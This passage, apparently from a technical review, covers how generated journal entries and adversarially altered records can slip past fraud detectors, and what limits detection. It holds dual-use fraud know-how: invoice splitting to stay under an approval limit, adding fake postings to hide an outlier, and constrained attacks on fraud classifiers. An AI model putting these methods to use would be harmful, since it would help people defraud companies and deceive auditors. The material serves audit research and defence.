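In one experiment, researchers asked a generative model for loans that met four conditions, including a credit score of at least 720. Only about 10% of real loans met all four, but all 300,000 generated loans did. Because a valid loan can fail these conditions, the experiment doesn't test accounting identities that every valid ledger must satisfy, such as equal debits and credits. The method can in principle handle such equations too. A rule like "stay below the approval limit" is much simpler and is no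 obstacle to a generator.

### Rare values

Generators tend to lose rare values because their training data contains so few examples of them. On the retailer's data, Long and colleagues also report β-recall, which measures how much of the real data's variety the generated rows cover. It was 72% for SMOTE, 24% for GReaT, 23% for TabSyn and under 2% for CTGAN.

*Beyond Marginals* (Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi, 2026) lists nine ways in which generated databases go wrong, including the loss of rare categories and of typical gaps in the data. Its test for rare categories is lenient, since a column passes if at least half of the categories that each make up less than 1% of the real data appear in the generated data.

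A generated ledger with no provisions, reversals or odd year-end adjustments would look suspiciously tidy, which is a problem for anyone replacing the whole ledger. A manager who only adds entries to a real ledger avoids this problem because the real ledger still contains those irregularities. In that case, a model that sticks to common values may even be an advantage.

### Links between records and order in time

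The generators above produce one row at a time. But a company's records are spread over many linked tables, where a payment refers to an invoice and the invoice refers to a supplier. Relational generators try to produce all the linked tables together.

*RelDiff* (Hudovernik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several generators on Berka, a database of bank records. The first column of figures shows how well each generator reproduced the number of linked records, such as transactions per account. The other columns show how closely correlations between fields in linked tables matched those in the real data. All figures are percentages.

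| Generator | Number of links | Tables one link apart | Tables three links apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDV (statistical) | 80.5 | 59.1 | 58.2 |
| TabularARGN (one field after another) | 85.2 | 72.8 | 59.3 |
| RC-TGAN (adversarial) | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| ClavaDDPM (diffusion) | 96.4 | 87.9 | 80.7 |
| RelDiff (diffusion) | 100.0 | 96.9 | 90.2 |

RelDiff's 100% score for the number of links is less impressive than its other scores, because it copies that number from the real database. It generates the network of links first and then fills in all the tables at once, so each record can depend on the records it links to. Most of the other methods generate the tables one by one and lose more of the connections between them with each step.

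*Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (Hudovernik, Jurkovič and Štrumbelj, 2024), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, tested six relational generators, two of them commercial. It found that none could produce a database indistinguishable from the original.

Gupta and colleagues scored three relational generators on the links between tables in an online shop's database. ClavaDDPM got 97.6%, the adversarial model RSDG 93.5%, and RC-TGAN 73.5%. But 35% of the score is for links that point to a record that exists, and all three generators get this right automatically because they create each parent record before attaching others to it.

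Checking that an entry refers to an existing record is a weak test in accounting. The 20 cross-linked clearings that nearly every detector missed also referred to real transactions, but the wrong ones. A correlation score is also insufficient, because it can show that customers with large invoices generally make large payments, but not that a particular payment matches its invoice to the cent.

Much less is known about how well these generators reproduce patterns over time, such as the monthly payroll, the rush of entries before the books close, or the usual delay between a supplier's invoice and its payment. Long and colleagues check whether an order comes before its delivery, but that involves only one row. Gupta and colleagues say their framework doesn't assess seasonal patterns or sequences of events.

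### Fake entries from an adversarial autoencoder

None of those evaluations used a general ledger. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (2019), was the first to generate fake journal entries. In its scenario, the manager described earlier trains a generator on the company's own entries and posts the results to hide a fraud that is already in the books or still to come. Auditors who reconcile the entries with the published accounts may notice nothing, because the company prepared those accounts from the same ledger.

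Schreyer and colleagues used an adversarial autoencoder, which combines the two older designs. An encoder compresses each ledger line into two numbers, which can be plotted as a point, and a decoder turns points back into ledger lines. A discriminator takes only the points as input.

The network trains on two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how badly the decoder rebuilds a line:

L₁ = γ · (error in the categories) + (1 − γ) · (squared error in the amounts)

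The error in the categories is a cross-entropy, which is large when the decoder gives the true value a low probability. The weight γ sets how much this error counts relative to the error in the amounts.

For the adversarial loss, the researchers chose in advance how the points should be arranged, for example in 25 round clusters on a grid. The discriminator receives some points z drawn from that arrangement and some points q(x) from the encoder. It estimates the probability d that a point came from the arrangement, and learns to minimise

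L₂ = −mean[log d(z)] − mean[log(1 − d(q(x)))]

The encoder learns to make the discriminator fail. If it succeeds completely, d is 0.5 everywhere and L₂ is 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

Training uses both a reconstruction loss and an adversarial loss because, with the reconstruction loss alone, two nearly identical invoices could end up at opposite ends of the map, as Schreyer and colleagues explain in their companion paper on detection. The adversarial loss pulls the points into clusters. Once the model had trained on 307,457 real ledger lines, each cluster corresponded to an accounting process, such as automatic payments, suppliers' invoices or movements of materials. Moving within a cluster changed details such as the amount or the account. Somebody who wants an inconspicuous supplier invoice for a certain amount can therefore look for it in the right part of the map.

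The companion paper uses the same kind of network as a detector. It flags lines that lie far from the centre of any cluster or that the decoder reconstructs poorly. Lines that a manager generates from near a centre would probably pass the first test, at least on the manager's own network. The auditors' network would have its own clusters, and the same lines might lie far from their centres.

The deepfakes paper also treats the discriminator's score as a sign of how likely a generated line is to escape the auditors. The score is a weak substitute for a test, because the discriminator was not trained on audit tests and it scores lines inside and outside the recommended region similarly. In examples from a second dataset of 533,009 lines of simulated mobile-money data, lines from the recommended region scored between 0.49 and 0.54, and lines from outside it scored between 0.38 and 0.46. One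 line with an amount of 4,095.49 counted as safe at 0.49, while a similar one with 4,236.12 fell outside at 0.46. The paper shows what generated entries look like and argues that they would pass, but it does not report how often they got past any rule, statistic or detector.

### Replacement: one invoice becomes five

The paper describes two kinds of attack. Replacement is aimed at rules. The manager removes a suspicious entry and posts several ordinary-looking ones instead.

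In the example, the company requires special approval for invoices above $25,000, and the original entry is for $47,632.45. The model generates five entries that have the same company code, accounts, profit centre and currency and differ only in their amounts.

| Entry | Amount | Share of the original | Above $25,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $47,632.45 | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | $2,381.62 | 5% | No |
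| 2 | $4,763.25 | 10% | No |
| 3 | $11,908.11 | 25% | No |
| 4 | $9,526.49 | 20% | No |
| 5 | $19,052.98 | 40% | No |
| Total of the five | $47,632.45 | 100% | Yes |

A rule that checks entries one at a time flags the original but none of the five entries that replace it. A rule for amounts just below the limit would probably miss them too, since the largest is almost $6,000 below it. The five entries add up to the original amount to the cent, so the account balances stay the same.

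But a test that adds up each supplier's invoices over a week or a month recovers the original $47,632.45 and flags it. The test needs no machine learning. It only has to look at entries together, which the single-entry rule doesn't do. It works only if the five entries name the same supplier and fall within the same period.

The amounts are exactly 5, 10, 25, 20 and 40% of the original, which a neural network picking from a continuous range would be very unlikely to produce. The shares seem to have been chosen by a person, and the paper doesn't explain how they came about. Calculating these amounts doesn't require a model. The model contributes the choice of the other fields, but here those are copied from the original entry.

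The generated lines are also incomplete. They have six coded fields and the amounts, but the examples show no supplier, date, user or description. The model processes each line separately, so neither training loss makes debits equal credits. The manager has to supply everything missing, and many of the tests described earlier check those fields.

### Augmentation: company for a lonely entry

Augmentation is aimed at statistical tests. The manager leaves the suspicious entry in the ledger and adds similar ones so that it no longer stands out. In the paper's example, a payment of 8,920.00 went to B24, an account the company seldom uses. The model produces 15 more payments to B24, with slightly different amounts and profit centres.

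How much this helps depends on the detector. If B24 had no other postings among the 307,457 lines, the account would add log 307,457, or about 12.6, to the payment's score in a detector that sums the rarity of each field. With 15 more postings, it would add about 9.9, which is still very high compared with the 4.6 added by an account that appears in 1% of lines. The score would fall much further in a detector that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, because the payment would have 15 close neighbours instead of none. These figures are illustrative, as the researchers didn't run either detector on the example.

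Augmentation also leaves the manager with more to explain than replacement does. The four generated amounts printed in the paper lie between 7,399.45 and 9,132.10. If all 15 generated amounts are in that range, the ledger records between about 111,000 and 137,000 in payments that never happened. The money is still in the bank, so the cash account no longer agrees with the bank statement. The manager could cancel the payments with further entries, but those would also need an explanation. An auditor who picks any of the 15 payments may ask for the invoice behind it.

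### Who could do this

The attacker first needs ledger data to train a model on. Schreyer and colleagues used a full year of one company's ledger and still had various training failures before they found stable settings. The attacker then needs posting rights, either their own or a subordinate's. Replacing an entry already in the books is harder than splitting it before it is posted, because accounting systems generally keep a record of reversals.

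The entries also have to agree with what happened outside the ledger. This may be manageable for the split invoice, unlike for the fake payments to B24. A company can settle five invoices with one bank transfer, so the cash could match. But somebody would have to produce five invoices in place of one, and if the supplier is honest, its books still show a single invoice for $47,632.45.

Of the three attackers, only the manager with ledger access meets these conditions. An employee filing an expense claim knows only their own past claims, which are far too few to train a model of the ledger, and someone else posts the claim. The employee can choose an ordinary amount and category from the expense policy alone, without a generative model.

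The outsider can't post ledger entries either, but can still split an invoice. A dishonest supplier that has guessed the approval limit can send five small invoices instead of one large one, and the company's own clerks will enter them. The ledger ends up with much the same five entries without a generator.

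## How far generated records can be told from real ones

A generator better than the one behind the payments to B24 would produce fakes that are harder to detect, and how much harder can be calculated. If a test uses only the record itself, the number of fakes it can catch is limited by how closely the fakes as a group resemble real records. Improving the detector cannot raise this limit.

### The limit for a single record

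The limit uses the total variation distance (TV), one of ten measures of difference that Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review. Take any set of possible records, such as all entries from the first half of a month, and compare the share of fakes that fall in it with the share of real records that do. TV is the largest gap that any such set can produce:

TV = max |F(A) − R(A)| = ½ Σ |F(x) − R(x)|

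where F and R are the probabilities among fake and real records, A is a set of records and x is a single possible record. TV is 0 when the two groups are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. If 55% of fakes and 50% of real entries come from the first half of the month, and the two groups are otherwise alike, TV is 0.05.

The records that a detector flags also form a set, for which F(A) is the detection rate, or recall, and R(A) is the false positive rate. The gap between them can't be larger than TV, so

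detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

A detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated records. With a TV of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector catches at most 5.1% of the fakes. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) derive the same bound for text in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, and *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) restates it for images. Both papers give the maximum ROC-AUC as ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is about 0.55 here.

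A detector may fall far short of the ceiling, depending on whether the difference between generated and real records is concentrated in a few telltale records or spread thinly over all of them. Both generators in this table have a total variation distance (TV) of 0.05.

| How the fakes differ | Share of real entries | Share of fakes | Most fakes caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
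| From the first half of the month | 50% | 55% | 0.11% |
| Tax code that rarely goes with the account | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

In the first case, the detector can flag only a few entries from the first half of the month, and those are hardly more likely to be fake than other entries. In the second, it flags every entry with the odd tax code and reaches the ceiling.

The best possible test compares how probable a record is among fakes with how probable it is among real records, and flags the record when the ratio is high enough. An auditor would need to know both probabilities exactly to use this test. Actual detectors have to estimate them, so they do worse.

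### Many records from one source

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that reliable detection of AI-generated text becomes impossible as the total variation distance between human and AI-generated text approaches zero. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that small differences can still be detected with enough samples, and that a tester often has many from the same author, such as all the posts from one social media account. An auditor may likewise have three years of invoices from one supplier or every expense claim an employee has made.

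To see how much the extra records help, it is easier to use another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL):

KL = Σ F(x) · log(F(x) / R(x))

KL adds up over independent records, so n records have n times the KL of one. Pinsker's inequality turns it back into a limit on TV:

TV over n records ≤ √(n · KL / 2)

Pinsker's limit reaches 1 when n · KL is 2, and from then on it rules nothing out, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality still gives a limit there. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) states it for n records as √(1 − exp(−n · KL)). If KL is 0.002 per record, the two limits are:

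| Records | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | No limit | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | No limit | 0.99 |

One record therefore provides almost no evidence of whether it is fake, but 500 records from the same source might provide useful evidence. The 0.71 figure is an upper bound on the gap between a test's detection rate and its false positive rate, and no test reaches it. If the only difference is that about 53.2% of fakes are dated in the first half of the month, compared with 50% of real records, KL is 0.002 and the best test on 500 records has a gap of only a little over 0.5.

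The type of difference also matters. For each of the two generators with a TV of 0.05, an auditor might test batches of 60 invoices that are either all fake or all real. A test for at least one odd tax code would flag about 96% of the fake batches from one generator and 6% of the real batches. For the other generator, a test that counts invoices from the first half of the month would flag only about one in five fake batches at the same 6% false-alarm rate. In hard cases like the second, halving TV roughly quadruples the number of records an auditor needs.

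Chakraborty and colleagues tested the idea on news articles and encyclopedia passages. As passages got longer, the ROC-AUC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, but longer passages still helped. A simple classifier's ROC-AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it saw two passages from the same source instead of one. If its scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81, so something else probably contributed. An invoice has far fewer words than a news article, so each invoice adds less evidence.

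### A few fakes in a large ledger

So far, each batch of records has been either all fake or all real. This fits an invented supplier, but a manager is more likely to put a few false entries into a genuine ledger. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, study the general form of this problem. Each record is fake with a small probability ε, and the test is for whether the collection contains any fakes.

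The calculation needs one more measure, the χ² distance:

χ² = Σ (F(x) − R(x))² / R(x)

It becomes large when fakes turn up where real records are rare. If only a share ε of the ledger is fake, the χ² distance between that ledger and a clean one is ε² times as large. Gibbs and Su show that KL is never greater than χ², so Pinsker's inequality gives

TV over the whole ledger ≤ √(n · ε² · χ² / 2)

With 50 fakes among 100,000 entries, ε is 0.0005 and n · ε² is 0.025. The rest depends on how odd each fake is.

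| What is odd about the 50 fakes | χ² | Ceiling on TV for the whole ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 55% come from the first half of the month, against 50% of real entries | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5.1% have a tax code found in 0.1% of real entries | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| All the amounts begin with 4, against 9.7% of real ones | 9.3 | 0.34 |
| All go to an account that 0.01% of real entries use | 9,999 | No limit |

The fakes that begin with 4 are like the 50 invented payments that failed the Benford test earlier. Those were easy to notice among 1,000 payments. Among 100,000 entries, about 9,690 real amounts begin with 4, and that number varies by about 94 from chance alone. The fakes add about 45, which is within that variation. But an account that normally has about ten postings and now has 60 is obvious.

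These calculations also show why a ledger-wide test can detect the presence of fakes without helping much. Suppose a detector's scores for real entries follow a bell curve, and each fake scores higher by the same amount. Cai and Wu give the smallest shift at which the presence of fakes becomes detectable, here √(ln(1/(n · ε²))), or about 1.9 standard deviations. The theory concerns ever larger collections, so this is only a rough guide for 100,000 entries. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* describes a test that works down to this limit. The test checks, at many different cut-offs, whether more records are extreme than chance would produce, and the auditor doesn't need to know how many fakes there are or how far they are shifted.

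But about 2,700 legitimate entries would also lie at least 1.9 standard deviations above the average. The auditor would learn that the ledger probably contains false entries, but not which ones. Each fake would need a shift of nearly 5 standard deviations to stand out individually.

### What a better generator can't fix

The calculations rely on simplifying assumptions about the ledger, the attacker and the evidence. Dropping these assumptions changes the results, and a better generator can make up for only some of the differences.

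Entries in a real ledger depend on one another, which can make a fake harder or easier to detect. A payroll run may post 500 nearly identical lines, from which an auditor learns little more than from one. Chakraborty and colleagues have a version of their theorem for dependent samples, in which the number of samples needed rises with the strength of the dependence. But links between entries can also expose a fake. A generator that draws each row separately might still reproduce single rows perfectly, so that its TV for one row is 0. In the real ledger, every payment matches its invoice, but in the generated one perhaps one in a thousand does, so the TV for an invoice and its payment together is about 0.999.

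A generator that produces linked tables can close part of this gap, and a manager who can read the whole ledger can copy real links. The detector's advantage lasts only where the attacker can't read or write the other record in the pair.

An attacker with too little data to learn a ledger's patterns can still add a few convincing records to it. "Convincing" here means that no test can reliably tell the enlarged set from an equally large genuine one. *Sample Amplification* (2019) shows that learning a distribution over k possible values takes a number of examples proportional to k, but adding one convincing record to a genuine set takes a number proportional to only √k. With 10,000 possible combinations of fields, an attacker would need something like 10,000 examples to learn the distribution but only something like 100 to add a record. *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification*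 (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to a much wider class of distributions.

This applies well to the manager with a year of ledger data, but the proof assumes that the tester sees only the enlarged set. An auditor with a copy of the original could find the additions by comparing the two.

The purpose of the fraud is harder to disguise. A stranger has to get the money into an account they control, whereas a row drawn at random from the company's normal payments would pay one of its usual suppliers. If 1% of legitimate invoices ask for payment to an account the company has never used, and all the false ones do, this field alone gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.99. No generator can reduce it without sending the money to somebody else. In a set of 100,000 invoices with 50 false ones, flagging every new account would catch all 50, along with about 1,000 legitimate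 invoices. But an existing supplier who overcharges doesn't need a new account, and a manager who invents revenue may not need to pay anyone. In these two cases, the constraint is on amounts and totals, because the false entries have to add up to enough to make the fraud worthwhile.

The bound also applies only to the data the test uses. If the auditor can compare the ledger with a bank statement, the relevant TV is measured over pairs of records, each made up of a ledger entry and a bank record. This TV can be close to 1 even when the ledger entry alone is flawless. A better generator doesn't change this if the attacker can't write or predict the bank's record.

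### Experiments with synthetic tables

Researchers often use a classifier two-sample test to measure how close generators come to a TV of 0.05. They mix equal numbers of real and generated rows from one table, train a classifier on part of the mixture and test how well it tells real from generated rows in the rest. If the accuracy is a, the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by 2a − 1, so TV must be at least that large. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that TV is small, because a different classifier might detect a difference that the first one missed.

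Kindji, Rojas Barahona and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-table Synthetic Tabular Data Detection*, asked whether one detector could do this for many tables. They distinguish four situations:

- the detector has trained on the same tables and the same generators
- the generator is new to it
- the table is new to it
- both are new to it

They tested the first and third. Their data came from 14 public tables, none of them a ledger, on subjects such as income, bank marketing, insurance, bike rentals and particle physics. The tables had between 1,338 and 166,821 rows. Four carefully tuned generators (TVAE, CTGAN, TabSyn and TabDDPM) each produced a synthetic version of every table. The best detection ROC-AUC was 0.78 on known tables with all four generators mixed, and 0.58 on unseen tables.

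Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild*, repeated the work with more detectors and more ways of encoding a row. These are the best results on known tables. The last column is calculated from the accuracy.

| Synthetic rows from | ROC-AUC | Accuracy | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVAE | 0.92 | 83% | 0.66 |
| CTGAN | 0.86 | 77% | 0.54 |
| TabSyn | 0.87 | 76% | 0.52 |
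| TabDDPM | 0.86 | 74% | 0.48 |
| All four mixed | 0.77 | 69% | 0.38 |

These generators were far from a TV of 0.05, although newer ones may be closer. Some of the differences between generated and real records may also be easy to remove. A simple classifier that read each row as a string of words scored 0.84 for TabSyn and 0.83 for TabDDPM, but only 0.52 when it received the same values as standardised numbers. This suggests that the generators wrote some values unusually, for example with too many decimals, which an attacker could correct by rounding, but the researchers did not investigate the cause.

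Even the results on known tables would be of limited use in an audit. The best detector for the mixed generators flagged about 66% of the synthetic rows and 28% of the real ones, as calculated from its accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and recall). At those rates, it would catch about 33 of the 50 fakes in the ledger of 100,000 entries and raise about 28,000 false alarms. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms but also catch fewer fakes.

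On tables the detectors hadn't been trained on, the best ROC-AUC was 0.60, with 52% accuracy. The detectors had learned what was odd about generated rows in particular tables, and little of this carried over to others. The synthetic rows came from the same generators as before, so they were no more realistic.

Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025) later improved on that figure in *Robust Detection of Synthetic Tabular Data under Schema Variability*. Their detector first encodes each column name with its value, then combines the results without regard to column order. A second part of the network predicts which table a row came from, and training penalises the detector for encoding information that helps this prediction. This should force the detector to rely on signs of generation that different tables share. On unseen tables it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.69 and an accuracy of 66%. BART and TaBERT,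 two existing language models trained on text or tables, did little better than guessing.

The improvement disappeared when the unseen tables also covered a different subject. Detectors trained on one group of tables (social, financial or scientific) and tested on another scored between 0.48 and 0.51. Hiding the column names and adding noise to the training data increased the best score to 0.55. These detectors were also trained on fewer tables, which probably lowered their scores.

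Kindji and colleagues' description of their results as the first strong evidence that detection is feasible in real-world conditions seems too optimistic for fraud. All the synthetic rows in their tests came from the same four generators as the training data, whereas an auditor would rarely know which generator a manager had used. An auditor could train a detector on a client's past ledger and imitations of it, so that the detector had at least been trained on the right table, but the training data would probably still not include output from the manager's generator. None of the three studies tested that situation or rows altered to avoid detection, and all their detectors judged one row at a time.

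### A generated row is not necessarily a fraud

Even a perfect detector of synthetic rows would miss most of the frauds described so far. Honest colleagues enter the outsider's invoice and the employee's claim, so those rows are not synthetic. Only the manager might post generated rows, and the manager could instead type the entries or copy real ones.

A detector of synthetic rows would also flag legitimate entries, because a company might use a model to estimate its month-end accruals (costs it has incurred but not yet received a bill for) or to fill in missing fields. If a ledger contained 2,000 such entries and 50 frauds, 20 of them generated, a perfect detector would flag 2,020 entries. Only about 1% of those would be fraudulent, and the detector would miss the other 30 frauds.

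## Altering a fraudulent record until the detector passes it

Evasion means changing or designing a fraudulent record so that a particular detector passes it. The attacker starts with a record that the detector would flag, such as a false invoice, and looks for a version that it would pass. If the attacker can test records against the detector, or guess how it works, that version doesn't need to resemble real records in every respect.

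### What the attacker optimises

Much of the theory comes from research on images, where tiny changes to the pixels can make a model misread a picture. If x is the original record, f the detector and δ the change, the attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) = legitimate, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is a budget that limits it. In an image, the budget keeps the change too small for people to notice.

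An attacker with full access to the model, known as white-box access, can calculate its gradient, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each field. The attack then moves every field a little in the direction that increases the error:

x ← x + α · sign(gradient)

Here α is the step size. The attack repeats this step and pulls back any field that has moved further than the budget allows. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a neural network that predicts credit defaults. A single small step of 0.05 standard deviations per field cut its ROC-AUC from 0.735 to 0.658.

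With black-box access, the attacker sees only the detector's output, which may be a score or just a yes or no. They can try many changes to a record and keep those that help. They can also train a copy of the detector, alter the record until it fools the copy, and hope that it fools the original too. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) tests this second approach on card fraud by altering fraudulent transactions to fool a logistic regression and then submitting them to a random forest. Both models were trained on the same dataset, an advantage that few outsiders would have.

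### Why image-style changes fail on tables

Suppose a simple detector gives each invoice points and flags it at 3 or more. An invoice gets 1 point for each standard deviation above the usual amount, 1 point if the amount is round, and 1.5 points if it asks for payment into a new bank account. A stranger's false invoice asks for a round amount, two standard deviations above the usual, to be paid into a new account, so it scores 4.5. The table shows the effect of an attack that can lower each field by up to 0.6.

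| Version of the invoice | Standard deviations above usual | Round amount | New account | Points | Could the stranger use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | No, the detector flags it |
| Every field lowered by 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | No, an account can't be 40% new |
| The same, with yes-or-no fields set to the nearest valid value | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | No, the money would go to the real supplier |
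| The same, with the account field left alone | 1.4 | 0 | 1 | 2.9 | Yes |

The second version isn't feasible. The third is feasible but outside the attacker's reach. The two conditions need separate definitions.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, write the rules of a table as a set Ω. It covers the limits of each field, its type (such as a whole number or a category), relations between fields, and fields that can't change. The permitted changes to a record x are then

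Δ(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ obeys Ω}

Zeng and colleagues treat the attacker's reach separately. They give each field j a value mⱼ, which is 1 if the attacker can edit the field and 0 if not, and require

δⱼ = 0 wherever mⱼ = 0

The attacker's chances also depend on what they know. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the fields of a card payment into those the attacker controls, those they know but can't change, and those they don't know. With the stranger's invoice, the attacker controls fields such as the amount and the description, knows but can't change the name of the supplier they are impersonating, and doesn't know the supplier's usual amounts or the company's purchase orders. A real supplier knows more of these fields, so it can better choose changes that will get a fraudulent invoice past the detector.

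### Attacks that obey the rules

Researchers have built several attacks that produce feasible records, and they differ mainly in how they search.

FENCE groups related fields, moves the one with the largest gradient in a group along that gradient, and adjusts the fields that depend on it. CAPGD also uses the gradient but subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the quantity it maximises. After each step, it recalculates any field that the others determine, such as a total. It halves its step size when progress stalls.

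MOEVA needs no gradient, so it also works on models such as decision trees, but it is slower than a gradient attack. It varies and combines a population of altered records over many generations, favouring those that the model misclassifies, that stay close to the original and that satisfy the rules. CAA runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails.

Simonetto and colleagues tried these attacks on five neural networks trained on loans from Lending Club, a US lending platform. They altered only loans that the model should reject. The figures are the percentage of those loans that each model still classified correctly. CPGD is the predecessor of CAPGD.

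| Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A bank that tested these models only with CPGD would have concluded that they were completely safe, but four of the five were almost useless against CAA. The other, STG, lost less than 20% of its accuracy.

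Gradient-based attacks can also fail where other attacks succeed. On a dataset of network traffic with 360 rules, CAPGD never fooled any of the five models, while MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy from 96.1% to zero. Two other models withstood both attacks.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 deep learning models in finance, healthcare and security. Companies often use gradient-boosted trees instead to detect fraud.

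### Learning the rules from data

All these attacks need a list of rules, which someone usually has to write by hand. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) finds the rules automatically. It searches a sample of real records for denial constraints, which are combinations of values that should never occur together, either in one record or across two. In accounts payable, a constraint might forbid two invoices from the same supplier from having the same number. The search tolerates a violation rate of up to 1%, so that a few odd records don't make it reject a useful rule.

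CaFA then attacks in two stages. The first uses the gradient, with step sizes scaled to each field, and tries to change as few fields as possible. In the second, a logic solver lets some of the record's fields vary and searches for values that satisfy all the mined rules. The attack requires full access to a neural network, although *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies it to another type of model.

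On a bank's marketing data, the best set of 5,000 mined rules accepted 88.3% of genuine records and rejected 75.1% of records that the researchers had deliberately broken. A far larger set rejected every broken record but accepted only 14.4% of the genuine ones.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether real phishing pages could be edited to match the altered records. They ran the attack on the fields describing 11 pages and were able to edit up to about 55% of the pages to match. Changing only a few fields helped more than following the mined rules, which didn't help because the mining software had missed subtle relations, such as those between different kinds of links.

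A manager could mine rules from the company's ledger in the same way. An outsider has no ledger to mine, but may not need one for an invoice, because an invoice's arithmetic and format are public knowledge.

### One attack under four protocols

In their FraudBench experiments, Zeng and colleagues show how much the choice of rules changes the result. They ran the CAPGD attack against a neural network under four protocols. The first lets the attack change anything. The second runs the same attack and then discards the invalid records. The third repairs the record after every step, and the fourth also freezes the fields the attacker can't edit.

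For the loan data, the main repair concerns the monthly instalment:

instalment = amount · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

where r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If the attack lowers the amount to $9,800, the instalment has to fall to $325.50. An ordinary gradient attack would move the two numbers independently and produce a loan that can't exist.

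For card payments, the main repair concerns categories. It stops the attack from creating a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

The table gives the number of valid records whose classification changed, averaged over three runs. IEEE-CIS contains real online card transactions, and Sparkov contains simulated ones.

| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Rules enforced during the attack | Rules enforced and only editable fields changed |
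|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

With invalid records discarded, the attack lowered the loan model's PR-AUC only from 0.308 to 0.306. The model looked safe only because the attack rarely produced a valid loan. When the attack followed the rules from the start, it succeeded thousands of times with the same budget. Judging from the sizes of the datasets and how the researchers split them, the test set had about 26,800 loans, so the rule-following attack changed the verdict on more than a tenth of them.

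The attack did better on loans when it could edit fewer fields because a larger share of the changed verdicts came from valid records, 100% under the fourth protocol compared with 73% under the third. The total number of changed verdicts works out to about 2,830 under both protocols, so freezing the other fields had almost no effect on how many verdicts the attack could change. Freezing them probably also stopped the attack from breaking rules that the instalment repair didn't cover.

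Out of roughly 11,800 transactions in IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 200 changed verdicts before the limit on fields and about four after it. PR-AUC recovered from 0.079 to 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack.

The results differ because the models rely on different fields. Borrowers state their own income and choose the amount, purpose and term of the loan, and altering these fields was enough to change the loan model's output. The card model relied mostly on fields that the payment platform calculates and the attacker can't edit.

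The invoice detector can show the same effect. Suppose it gave only 0.5 points per standard deviation, 0.5 for a round amount and 3 for a new account. The stranger's original invoice would still score 4.5, but the version that passed before would score 3.7. Even an invoice for an ordinary amount would score 3 for the new account and be flagged. But the detector would also flag every honest supplier that changes banks.

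### Limits of the loan result

The loan data is about default, which isn't the same as fraud, since most people who fail to repay a loan didn't lie on the application. Some of the changes might not be deceptive, because a borrower who asks for less money may really be more likely to repay. The result shows that a model can depend heavily on fields the applicant controls, but not how often lying would work.

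FraudBench also counts every changed verdict, in either direction. Some of the 2,832 loans may therefore be good ones that the model switched to rejecting, which would not help a fraudster.

The budget lets each field move by a tenth of a standard deviation, regardless of how much money the change would cost the thief or how hard it would be to make. A thief who lowers the amount of a false invoice by $500 loses $500, while rewording the description is free and getting a matching purchase order may require an accomplice. The budget is also too strict in one respect. Lunghi and colleagues point out that people see only the few transactions that the detector flags. A card thief therefore has no reason to stay close to an original record if a completely different one would pass.

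### Attacks on tree models

CAPGD needs a gradient, so Zeng and colleagues couldn't use it to attack standalone gradient-boosted trees. They tested the trees with the black-box Square Attack instead, without enforcing the rules during the attack. On the loan data, the attack changed 290 of the tree model's verdicts and 2,797 of the neural network's. But on IEEE-CIS, the trees' PR-AUC fell to 0.037, lower than the neural network's 0.109.

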